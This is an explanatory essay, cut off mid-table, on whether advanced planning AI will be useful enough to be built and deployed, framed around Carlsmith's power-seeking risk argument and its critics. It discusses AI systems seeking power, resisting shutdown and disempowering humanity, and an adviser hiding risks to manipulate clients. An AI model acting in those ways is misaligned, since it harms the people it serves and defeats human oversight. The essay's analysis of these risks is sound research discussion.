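# How Useful Advanced Planning AI Will Be, and What That Means for Its Deployment and Risk

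## What advanced planning systems are and why their usefulness matters

One prominent worry about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that make and carry out plans, and understand the human world well enough to work out what they could do with more money, computers or control. If such a system's goals differed from the ones its makers intended, it might have reason to take power from people and keep it. An obvious question is why anyone would build planning AI if it is dangerous.

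The usual argument is that people will build advanced planning AI because it is useful. Companies, governments and armies have goals that usually take planning to achieve, so a machine that planned better than any person would be worth a great deal to them. If simpler machines could do the valuable work, though, people would have much less reason to build the dangerous kind.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith set out the worry as an explicit argument and gave each step a probability. Later critics and modellers have often worked from that version. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help design Claude's character, so he now works for one of the developers whose incentives are at issue.

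### The three properties

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which must have all three properties.

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system that was better at hacking than any human might therefore qualify even if it was bad at other tasks. This standard is well short of what people usually mean by human-level AI, let alone superintelligence, and Carlsmith says he errs towards including systems that might not be very threatening. An APS system can also consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they automate the task more or less completely.

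Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith's example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The traveller predicts what each action will lead to (this flight lands by noon) and picks actions whose outcomes score well on some criteria (cheap, quick, no dawn start). A machine only has to come close enough to running an algorithm with these two parts that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. It doesn't have to plan all the time, have long-term or unchanging goals, or maximise anything in the mathematical sense. A system that can only answer questions may still qualify.

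Some fairly modest systems pass this test. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves, and so do various self-driving cars, at least as Carlsmith understood them in 2021. Thermostats and forest fires don't pass, no matter how reliably they produce the same result.

Language models are harder to classify. Suppose someone gives a text predictor the opening words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" and it writes a good one. Carlsmith does not count this alone as agentic planning, because the system may not have produced the text in order to bring anything about. In a February 2025 essay, he returns to the case and notes that such a model does not choose its words by predicting their consequences and comparing those with the consequences of other words. The essay therefore separates the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives. People have the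 ability too, but planning doesn't drive much of what they do, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove.

The third property, strategic awareness, means that the system plans with a model of the world broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could predict, about as accurately as a person, what would happen if it gained more computing power or resisted being switched off, and whether it uses that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo fails because it plans with a model of only the Go board. Self-driving cars probably fail too, since they plan with something like a route map and short-range predictions of what other road users will do, which cover little of the human world. A language model with a rich picture of human affairs could also fail if it never used that picture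 to make plans.

Planning and strategic awareness matter because of instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with a very wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals may all have reason to want them. But a system can act on that reason only if it plans with a model that includes money, computing power and the possibility of being shut down. Carlsmith contrasts a system that does so with an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

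These definitions are imprecise, and Carlsmith lists confusion over such concepts among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a 2023 article that builds a probability model on Carlsmith's premises, drew comments from a workshop. Participants found "advanced capabilities" too vague and wanted to replace it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. They also noted how much APS systems can differ from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. A system could match humans at everything that takes under a minute of thought and still have almost none of the capabilities of an APS system. A sceptic can therefore accept that AGI will arrive and still doubt that anyone will build APS systems, and the participants expected many sceptics to take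 this position.

The planning condition, at least, is no longer hypothetical. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that AI agents of the time could already plan, acted on their plans, stuck to them and aimed at real outcomes, "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to tell whether they considered ways of seizing power when searching for plans, or whether their aims extended far enough into the future to make power worth seeking.

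### The argument in six premises

The argument covers the period up to 2070. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that every premise is true. The last column of the table shows the running product.

| | Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
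| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
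| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

"Misaligned" behaviour here means unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objective. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has behaved in a way nobody intended, but it isn't misaligned, because its objective was fine. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

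Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that do not fit all six, and he calls the numbers subjective and unstable. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to above 10%. The note announcing the change has no new figures for the separate premises, so the 80% for incentives dates from 2021.

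The second premise, the incentive premise, makes the claim about usefulness, and at least one critic of the argument leaves it unchallenged. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation of the argument and discusses objections to the other five premises. One might doubt that such powerful systems are feasible, question what disempowerment would amount to, or deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad's own objections are to the third and fourth premises, particularly the idea that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

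Carlsmith put the chance that this claim is false at 20%, though it may seem obvious. This is mostly because planning combined with strategic awareness might turn out not to be that useful, or not to be necessary, even for tasks that seem to call for it. Collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, might do those tasks instead.

Carlsmith expects systems that are not APS systems to play a key part in the economy whatever happens. For the premise to be false, they would have to be "basically the only game in town". Evidence that simple systems do a great deal of valuable work therefore does not count for much against the premise, which could still be true if planning systems were clearly better, or cheaper to make, for a minority of tasks that matter a lot to someone.

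### Usefulness, incentive and deployment

Discussions of the incentive premise tend to conflate several claims that can be true or false separately. Suppose a drug company is choosing software for its research programme, and an APS system would design and run experiments very well. The system is then useful to the company because it helps with a task the company values. Its comparative usefulness is how much more useful it is than the best system that lacks planning or strategic awareness. If a set of narrower tools, with chemists making the decisions in between, would find nearly as many drugs, then the APS system's comparative usefulness is low. In translation, an APS system might do superb work and still have almost no comparative usefulness.

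A strong incentive is different from usefulness because it depends on cost and on what developers know how to make. Carlsmith uses tables as an example. If people pay well for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, he will say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, the drug company could have a strong incentive to buy the planning system even if its comparative usefulness is nil, because it is what the suppliers can make cheaply. The incentive can also be weaker than the usefulness would suggest because, as Carlsmith notes, the risks of planning systems might push developers towards other kinds.

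A useful system may still not be deployed. Deploying a system means using it where it can affect the world, which includes using it inside the company that built it or having it give advice that people act on. A drug company might buy planning software but keep it out of the laboratory because its lawyers object to the liability. On Carlsmith's account, the decision to deploy depends on what decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and on the costs and benefits they consider, and usefulness bears most directly on the benefits.

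Carlsmith's wording blurs the distinction between building and deploying APS systems. In his introduction, the second premise is that there will be strong incentives to "build and deploy" them, but the version to which he assigns 80% mentions only building. The calculation therefore has no separate probability for deployment. Deployment enters through the third premise, which involves systems that look attractive to deploy, and the fourth, which assumes that some of those systems are in use. Anyone who expects developers to build planning systems but not deploy them should therefore lower the probability of the fourth premise and may leave the second unchanged.

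Carlsmith gives three reasons for expecting the incentives to be strong. First, planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the tasks people want done. Second, with the techniques available, training a planning system may be the most efficient way to automate a task that does not strictly require one. Third, both properties might emerge in sufficiently sophisticated systems, whether or not anyone wanted them. He puts most weight on usefulness, by which he means usefulness compared with other systems. If APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want AI to do, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort". The other two reasons would still stand, which may be why he does not say he would drop the premise.

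### Where the views part

Some people expect planning systems to be so much more useful than anything simpler that developers will find them very hard to resist. Others expect specialised tools and modular systems to do most of the valuable work. Modular systems combine several specialised components, sometimes with human steps between them, to do a larger job. A third group thinks the comparison matters less than it seems, because current ways of building AI will produce planning systems whether or not they are especially useful.

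The three views differ mostly in degree, and one person can hold much of each. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that AI companies are already aiming at systems that make plans and act on them, since a good assistant or employee has to do both. He also thinks that people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work out of AI that lacks the dangerous properties, and that some of those properties might arise in systems whose designers never intended them.

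Evidence should help settle some of this disagreement, because AI agents are now in use and have a record of how valuable they are and how much of that value comes from planning. That record is less informative about a second dispute, over whether developers will deploy a useful system they know is risky. The remaining dispute is over how much an overall estimate like Carlsmith's 5% moves when someone changes only the assumed usefulness of planning systems, and whether the other numbers in the table can stay the same when that one changes.

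## The case that planning systems will be very useful

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting developers to build APS systems is that planning works well in unfamiliar situations. People who face a complicated situation and can't rely on trial and error usually predict what each option would lead to and pick the one with the best result. Carlsmith thinks much valuable work is like this, including making and selling products, running scientific experiments, and pursuing political or military goals. He expects that if AI systems couldn't plan, what they could do would be severely restricted.

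### Where planning and strategic awareness come in

Suppose a company asks an AI system to develop a new bicycle lock and sell it at a profit. Some of the work needs no planning. To find the best wording for an online advert, the system can show each of a hundred versions to a few thousand people and keep the one that sells the most locks. Trial and error works well here because mistakes do little harm and the results come back within hours.

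But the company can't launch the lock a hundred times. It has to choose a factory, a price and a launch date before it knows how buyers will respond, and these choices affect one another. The cheapest factory, for example, may be too slow to deliver before the spring, when most people buy bicycles. To choose well, the system has to predict the results of each combination and compare them, which is planning. Many smaller jobs within the project also require planning. Carlsmith mentions gathering information, communicating with the people involved and dividing up resources.

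The system needs strategic awareness because the plan depends on other people. It needs to know that a large retailer can demand a discount, that a rival might sue over a patent, and that an exclusive contract with the only supplier of a certain steel would keep competitors out. A system that didn't know these facts about who has power over whom would be bad at business. One that did would need little more to work out what it could do with a bigger budget, or what would happen to sales if the company switched it off. Carlsmith makes a similar point about business, military and political strategy. If people want AI for these, they have reason to build systems that can recognise and use real-world sources of power.

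Carlsmith argues that even a system that only makes predictions or gives advice may do better if it can plan which data to gather, what to pay attention to, and which line of reasoning to follow. Planning helps with research for a similar reason. A laboratory can't run every possible experiment, so choosing the next one well means predicting what each would reveal. But this supports the incentive premise less strongly than the bicycle lock does, because a system could plan its own experiments very well with no idea of what it would gain from controlling people, and it would then not be an APS system.

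*Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, makes a broader claim. Its main author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI risk for over two decades. He sees consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions for their predicted effects, almost everywhere. People go to an airport because they want to be somewhere else later, and a chess program picks moves by looking at the positions they lead to. Humans can also link actions across very different areas of life: a good chess move may help to win a tournament, the prize money can pay for a rental car, and the winner can drive it to a supermarket to buy milk. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could learn many areas and reason across them like this would matter from almost any point of view.

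Some of Yudkowsky's examples involve no planning. Natural selection produced spiders whose webs catch prey, without any model of spiders or flies. A program trained to play Pong may just repeat movements that won points before. Yudkowsky calls such cases pseudoconsequentialist and notes that they depend on the world staying much as it was. Human genes, for instance, did not adjust at once when people started using contraception.

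A system that has practised a task many times under stable conditions can do it well by habit. Planning is most useful when conditions change or the system gets only one attempt, and Carlsmith makes his claim mainly about settings of that kind. The usefulness of planning systems therefore depends on how much valuable work is like launching the lock rather than testing the adverts, which neither writer tries to measure.

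Yudkowsky also doubts that people can easily remove planning from an AI and keep it useful. An "oracle", for example, is a proposed kind of AI that only answers questions, but many of its suggested uses involve asking for a plan that humans then carry out. Another proposal is to train an AI to imitate a person, but if the person plans, the AI has to represent that planning internally to imitate it. Yudkowsky concludes only that research on such designs is much harder than it sounds, not that it is hopeless.

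### Why people might prefer agents to advisers

An obvious compromise is to let the AI plan and let people decide whether to act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed something like this, which he called "tool AI", and gave Google Maps as an example. The software compares routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in most software, so Karnofsky thought even a very advanced AI could stop before acting and still be extraordinarily useful.

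Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, argues against this idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he has since updated. His first reason is that people want results and have little use for advice as such. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving, and someone who asks which shares to buy wants to make money. "Autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want", Branwen writes. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure for them to continue.

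Asking for human approval also takes time. Branwen appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it is sped up. If people's work takes up a share h of the total time and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. This can never exceed 1/h, however large s gets. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, so improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions.

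The same rule implies that keeping people involved slows a job by a larger factor as AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to check the work. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time. If better AI cuts the other nine hours to nine minutes, and the check still takes an hour, dropping it would make the job more than seven times faster.

People may also stop adding much to what planning systems can do alone. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, wins came increasingly from the opposing player's mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and today people contribute mainly by preparing openings.

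Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because the rules never change, everyone can see who won, and a bad move harms nobody. Human approval matters more where errors do serious damage or are hard to spot. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran up large losses before its staff could work out what was wrong. This doesn't surprise him, since a firm that trades at high speed can't have many people checking its software's decisions. But the case also illustrates why a company might accept slower software that people can check. The balance between speed and human approval will vary by task, so the argument makes it likely that people will want agents for some important work, but doesn't show that they will want them for most of it.

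Branwen's second reason is that agents will think better as well as act better. A system can learn more from the same resources if it chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to spend on each problem. Statisticians who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop it with a fraction of the participants a fixed-size trial would need. Many neural networks similarly use attention, which gives some parts of an input more weight than others and has brought large gains in tasks such as translation.

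The same kind of thinking can improve advice. When thousands of drivers follow the same directions, they change the traffic and sometimes make it worse. A route planner that accounted for this effect could give better directions, even though it doesn't control any of the cars.

The essay also contains a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to only give advice, which makes it as good as a tool, and it can do better when acting helps. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, and leaves out the harm an agent could do by acting, which was the reason for proposing tools.

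This second reason also doesn't fully support Carlsmith's premise, because Branwen counts as agency many choices that have nothing to do with power over people. A network that gives more weight to certain words in a sentence doesn't need information about who could switch it off, and may not be planning at all. Branwen also concedes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Today's language models learned most of what they know by predicting text they didn't choose. But he claims that reinforcement learning is still the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

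The first reason supports the premise more directly, because getting results in business or war means dealing with people. Developers have also behaved as Branwen predicted. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because doing so makes business sense and users want it.

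### Would the same doubts have applied to cars?

Carlsmith is wary of arguments like these, including his own. Evolution gave humans a certain way of doing things, and very different processes produce AI. His impression is that people have a poor record when they argue that AI will need a particular ability for some task because humans use it. When he wrote, AI systems could write complex code and play the strategy game StarCraft to some extent, and it was unclear whether they planned. One might have expected both tasks to take high-level planning. Self-driving cars also managed with less understanding of the world than one might have expected.

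He also gives some general reasons why an automated economy might make little use of APS systems, besides their risks and the fact that many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need them. Specialised workers and machines often do better than general ones. The AI systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might indicate what will matter economically later. Developers might also avoid planning systems because such systems could deserve moral concern.

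Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought reasons of this kind were too weak to justify 20% doubt. He imagined applying them to self-propelled vehicles when steam engines were new. Early engines were too heavy and weak to move themselves, and a sceptic could have taken that as a clue to which engines would matter economically. Other items on Carlsmith's list apply just as easily. Pumping water out of a mine doesn't require an engine that travels, and on any single route a specialised machine such as a conveyor belt might outperform a vehicle. Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks people at the time could reasonably have been more than 90% confident that self-propelled vehicles would be useful if anyone managed to build them. If so, similar doubts don't require anyone to lower their confidence that APS systems will be useful to 80%.

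He also used the comparison to suggest why general-purpose machines do well. A car is often not the ideal machine for a particular journey, but one factory can make cars that suit almost every journey. Similarly, a developer could spend a fortune on a single planning system and then copy it for almost any task, even if specialised tools would do most of them better. On this view, developers could have a strong incentive to build APS systems even if the systems' comparative usefulness were low or negative for most individual tasks.

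A commenter objected that Kokotajlo was not taking hindsight bias seriously enough. It's very hard to set aside what we now know about the usefulness of cars when judging what people should have believed two centuries ago. The commenter would want to study the alternatives that existed at the time before assigning a probability much above 90%. Another objection was that Carlsmith had given the premise a probability of 80%, so he already expected doubts this strong to turn out wrong about four times in five. One technology about which such doubts were wrong is therefore no evidence against his figure.

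Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He replied that he meant the analogy only to show that one can sometimes be more than 90% confident despite doubts like Carlsmith's, and that he would still have to give positive reasons for such confidence about APS systems. He also granted that the analogy wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't share his view of what people should have believed about cars.

Kokotajlo's car analogy is weak evidence because he chose cars knowing that they had succeeded. A fair test would start with technologies that looked obviously useful in advance, including those that failed, and count how often the doubters were right. But his comparison does show that the more general items on Carlsmith's list are weak, because they would apply to almost any new technology. Someone who expects planning systems to disappoint needs reasons specific to planning.

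Kokotajlo also argues, without relying on cars, that intuitions about what a task requires are often right. Programs that play board games do search through future moves, warehouse owners did end up using mobile robots, and cruise missiles do steer themselves. He suspects that people remember the cases where intuitions failed more because of a selection effect, in which researchers tend to take up a problem once it starts to look solvable, and problems with an unexpected shortcut look solvable sooner. The commenter replied that this doesn't explain cases like chess, which researchers thought important long before they had a feasible approach. If chess also turned out to have a shortcut, that is good evidence that the intuitions were bad.

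The other argument, which Kokotajlo credits to Branwen, is that some tasks people want done are agentic by definition. Suppose someone wants a machine to gather data, build a general model of the world, use that model to plan how to reach some goal, and carry out the plan. Any system that does all this is an agent, although on Carlsmith's definitions it could be made of modules that are not individually agents.

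### What the 80% referred to

In 2025 the 80% figure drew a much harsher attack from Yudkowsky, in the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. The post, by someone at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about whether working for modest changes at AI companies helps people think clearly about AI. Yudkowsky asked how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he said involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

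Yudkowsky also accused Carlsmith of the "multiple stage fallacy", his name for making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps, giving each a middling probability and multiplying the probabilities. He made the accusation again that December in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, without mentioning the 80%. The objection applies to the whole calculation, so it could be correct even if 80% was a sensible probability for the second premise.

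Another commenter pointed out that Carlsmith had given 80% to a different claim, that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems. That is a much stronger claim than that somebody will try, and APS systems are a much narrower category than agentic AI. A simple agent that books flights, for example, isn't an APS system. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter agreed with him about the multiple stage fallacy, and said that AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

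This commenter put the probability of the premise at about 90%, or perhaps 95% on further thought. Most of the remaining doubt was about timing. By the time anyone can build APS systems, another kind of AI might look more competitive but narrowly miss the definition, perhaps because it plans without an accurate picture of the effects of having power over people. Or APS systems might become attractive only long after other systems had automated the whole economy, a case the commenter didn't want to count.

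Another commenter in the thread thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet that people would spend more than $1 billion a year towards building APS systems, a standard they thought Carlsmith would have accepted in 2021. They had trouble imagining any definition of strong incentives that was not already met. The commenter who had said 90% replied that strong incentives meant much more than $1 billion, for APS systems specifically, when they become feasible. That commenter also thought it very likely that people would already pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system.

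A participant then complained that Carlsmith gives little indication of what counts as "strong". The complaint is partly fair, because his example of flammable tables shows which kinds of reason count as incentives but not how large an incentive has to be. The closest he comes to a threshold is his remark that if the premise is false, basically the only systems that matter will be non-APS systems. The accompanying table shows what present spending on AI agents implies under each reading of "strong".

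| What "strong incentives" could mean | What present spending implies |
|---|---|
| Somebody tries to build agentic AI. | This is already true, since several companies sell AI agents. |
| People spend over $1 billion a year towards building APS systems. | This is already true if spending on ever more capable agents counts, as it probably should. |
| People spend far more than that on APS systems once they are feasible, even with other kinds of AI available. | Present spending makes this more likely but can't settle it, because some of the competing systems may not exist yet. |
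| Buyers would pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system. | Spending is only indirect evidence. Investors who put large sums into agents presumably expect buyers to pay a lot for better ones. |
| APS systems do some important work that would otherwise go to other kinds of AI. | The answer depends on whether the agents that people pay for have all three APS properties, and spending totals don't show that. |

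The premise has already come true on the first two readings, so anyone who uses them today should put its probability close to 100%. An estimate of 80% could still have been reasonable in 2021, since most claims given that probability should come true. Several people in the thread made a similar point about Yudkowsky's tone. One said that someone who makes a clear prediction in advance deserves credit, but that calling the answer obvious afterwards adds no evidence. Another defended him, saying that he was diagnosing a bad way of thinking and that people can learn from such a mistake even if they would have made it themselves.

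Carlsmith was mostly unsure about the comparative usefulness of APS systems, and the later readings are closer to that question. Spending alone can't settle it, since a company might spend billions on agents only because its engineers know how to build little else. One would also need to know how much of the same work the best systems that don't plan could do for customers.

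## The case that simpler systems will do most of the valuable work

Planning systems could do excellent work and still add little if simpler systems could do most of it nearly as well. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and many of his reasons come from an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. Some of Garfinkel's considerations are about what valuable work requires, and others are about drawbacks of planning systems that could put developers off even if the systems were very useful.

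### What the work requires

Many tasks don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith lists translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond. A translation program doesn't have to choose between courses of action or model who could switch it off. Carlsmith limits this claim to current levels of performance, since a much better translator might work differently inside. But the list of such tasks could be long. The company with the new bicycle lock could use simple systems to forecast sales at each price, check contracts for unusual terms and look for weak points in the design, and its managers could combine the results themselves.

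Practice can also replace planning. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report argues that a system could in principle learn any useful behaviour from experience alone. AlphaGo chooses its moves partly by simulating how the game might continue, but the reviewer thinks a version without this ability could match it after enough games. Planning would then mainly reduce the amount of experience a system needs. That reduction can be very large, and the reviewer gave the incentive premise an 80% probability, the same as Carlsmith, mainly because planning systems may be the most efficient kind to develop.

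Carlsmith replied with cases where practice isn't possible, such as landing on a new planet and building a working car from its strange materials by a deadline. He finds it hard to see how a system could do this without predicting the results of its actions. But few jobs are this unfamiliar, and machines can collect experience much faster than people. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of self-driving cars. A thousand cars that pool their data gain experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and each can download what the developer learns from it. A large fleet would regularly meet hazards, such as an icy bridge, that a single driver meets once every ten years.

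A situation that is new to a person may be routine for a machine that has records of many similar cases, so planning has a clear advantage in fewer tasks. A system with records of a hundred thousand product launches might choose a good price for a new bicycle lock without much planning. Pooled experience helps less when opponents adapt, because last year's records don't show how a rival will respond to this year's strategy. Carlsmith's case for planning systems relies heavily on business, war and politics, where opponents do adapt.

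Specialised systems may also need less planning and less knowledge of the world than general ones. A machine that fits one part in a factory doesn't need to understand the business. Engineers can tune a specialised product further, too. Carlsmith borrows Garfinkel's example of a phone, whose camera and torch are worse than the best separate ones. But most people carry the phone, and Carlsmith also uses it to show the advantages of generality. One device can be cheaper to make than several, and a general robot doesn't need replacing whenever the factory changes its product. Specialisation doesn't rule out planning. A system could be superb at planning cancer research, understand what it would gain from more power, and be useless at everything else.

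Garfinkel's list also treats the limits of existing AI as evidence of what the economy will use, although Carlsmith thought that in 2021 these limits partly reflected what developers knew how to build. Companies now sell agents that make and follow plans, which suggests that the economy will use planning AI. Both observations are weak evidence, because companies can only sell what they can make.

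The remaining considerations are that planning systems may be dangerous and may deserve moral concern. Neither makes the systems less useful. A hospital might choose a simpler system because it fears what a planning system could do, and a developer might not want to create something whose interests matter morally. How much these concerns reduce the incentive to build or use planning systems depends on who is deciding. Carlsmith expects some people to worry less than others about both, and he thinks the moral concerns could be widely ignored.

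### Code, StarCraft and driving

Carlsmith warns that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task needs, and the warning also applies to tasks that animals do. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, and someone who had heard only the arguments that planning is useful might expect them to be planning ahead.

His three examples from AI support different conclusions. The self-driving cars he had in mind did plan, so they show only that a machine can drive without a broad picture of the world. StarCraft and code are better evidence that planning is unnecessary, but only if those systems worked without it, and he wasn't sure they did. Code was perhaps the most surprising case, since a language model could write it just by continuing a piece of text.

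The code example is out of date in one respect. Language models of the time mostly wrote short pieces of code from a description, which turned out to need little planning. Today's coding agents handle whole projects. They typically read the existing code, list the steps, run tests and revise their approach when a test fails, which is much closer to planning. This doesn't prove that whole projects require planning, because a fixed sequence of simpler programs might manage some of them. But people who thought coding needs planning may have been wrong about small tasks and still be right about the larger jobs that customers pay for.

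### From tool AI to AI services

Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, long before today's language models. The proposal is hard to use as evidence against the incentive premise, both because of Branwen's objections and because a system that can't act and only answers questions may still be an APS system.

Drexler's report describes how a whole economy could automate its work without relying on a general agent. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. No service requires every ability. Creating new services requires AI research, but that can also be divided into services, such as designing training methods, running tests and designing chips. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. By definition, these would cover everything a general agent could do, so he argues that such agents would offer "no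 compelling value".

Drexler uses cancer research to show the difference. Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer, which might steal resources or kidnap people as test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system such a broad job. Many systems could each do part of the research, while people oversee the work with help from AI that predicts what humans would approve of.

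Engineering design is his more detailed example. One component discusses with the customer what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score the results, and a shared library stores the designs worth reusing. People stay involved because finding out what they want is part of the job. The work has limits on materials, time and cost, and no component has the task of improving itself or steering the wider world.

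Drexler also suggests a way to stop AI advisers from manipulating their clients. Suppose a plan would earn $10 million if the client adopted it, and the client has a 50% chance of doing so. If developers train the adviser to maximise what the client actually earns, its expected score is $5 million. By hiding the plan's risks, it might raise the chance of adoption to 90% and its expected score to $9 million. If developers instead score the adviser on what the plan would earn once adopted, its score is $10 million however likely adoption is, so it gains nothing by hiding the risks. Drexler admits that competition may still favour advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good.

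He expects leaders to keep making strategic decisions themselves. Machines may take over missile guidance and financial trading, where speed matters most, but strategies usually develop over months or years. If a system can make excellent strategic decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and people will have time to choose between them. US nuclear strategy, for instance, provides for very fast strikes, but planners have worked on it for decades.

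Someone could accept most of Drexler's argument and still accept the incentive premise. Drexler argues mainly against general agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and Carlsmith points out that an APS system doesn't have to do either. Drexler also expects people to want AI that plans and acts in the world, and he counts agents with limited tasks among his services. An agent that negotiates supply contracts better than any human, and understands what its client could do with more control over suppliers, could be both a service in Drexler's sense and an APS system in Carlsmith's. Drexler even thinks somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to.

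Language models have also weakened part of Drexler's case. In 2019, he thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. That combination is still unusual, but a single language model can now converse, translate, summarise reports and write code, so generality has been easier to achieve than he expected. Companies still adapt these models to particular jobs and connect them to other software, which is closer to what he described.

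### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a prominent proposal for useful AI without agency, would explain and predict the world but not act in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put it forward in 2025. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the underlying bet that developers should see less deception and power-seeking if they put growing capability into theories, predictions and well-judged uncertainty instead of open-ended agency. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal to build an alternative to the leading companies' AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

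The core of the design is a Predictor, which estimates how likely events are and what effects actions would have. Its training data separate what people have said from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The data record only that the company made the announcement, and the Predictor has to judge the product's safety from all the evidence. The paper also describes a form of training meant to remove any incentive for the Predictor to bring about a preferred outcome, such as the incentive a forecaster who owns shares has to talk up their price.

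*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by researchers at LawZero and several universities, gives a formal argument that an AI system could predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. Training aims to make the system's predictions approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities someone should assign after combining their initial beliefs with the evidence.

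This kind of argument is about safety and can't show how useful a Predictor would be. To find that out, researchers would need to compare a working system with agents on the same jobs. *AI and World Models*, which proposes a related design, still treated the feasibility of Scientist AI as an open question in January 2026. In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building the honest AI.

One planned use for Scientist AI is to guard other AI systems. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and the company could block the patch if harm seemed too likely. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents LawZero's system as a way to watch and block models that companies are already running. Guarding agents makes sense only if people keep running them, presumably because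 they find them useful, so this use is not evidence that simpler systems can replace agents. A better test would be whether scientists with a good Predictor could make discoveries about as fast as a planning system could.

A company could also turn a Predictor into a planner by generating many possible actions, using the Predictor to forecast the outcome of each, and carrying out the one with the best forecast. The guarantees in *Safety from Honesty* do not rule this out.

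### A chief executive's job in four parts

Carlsmith describes a similar arrangement, which Garfinkel suggested to him. A company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning, so it divides the work between four components:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Proposer | Produces plans that the earnings predictor will rate highly |
| Earnings predictor | Forecasts how each plan would affect the company's long-term earnings |
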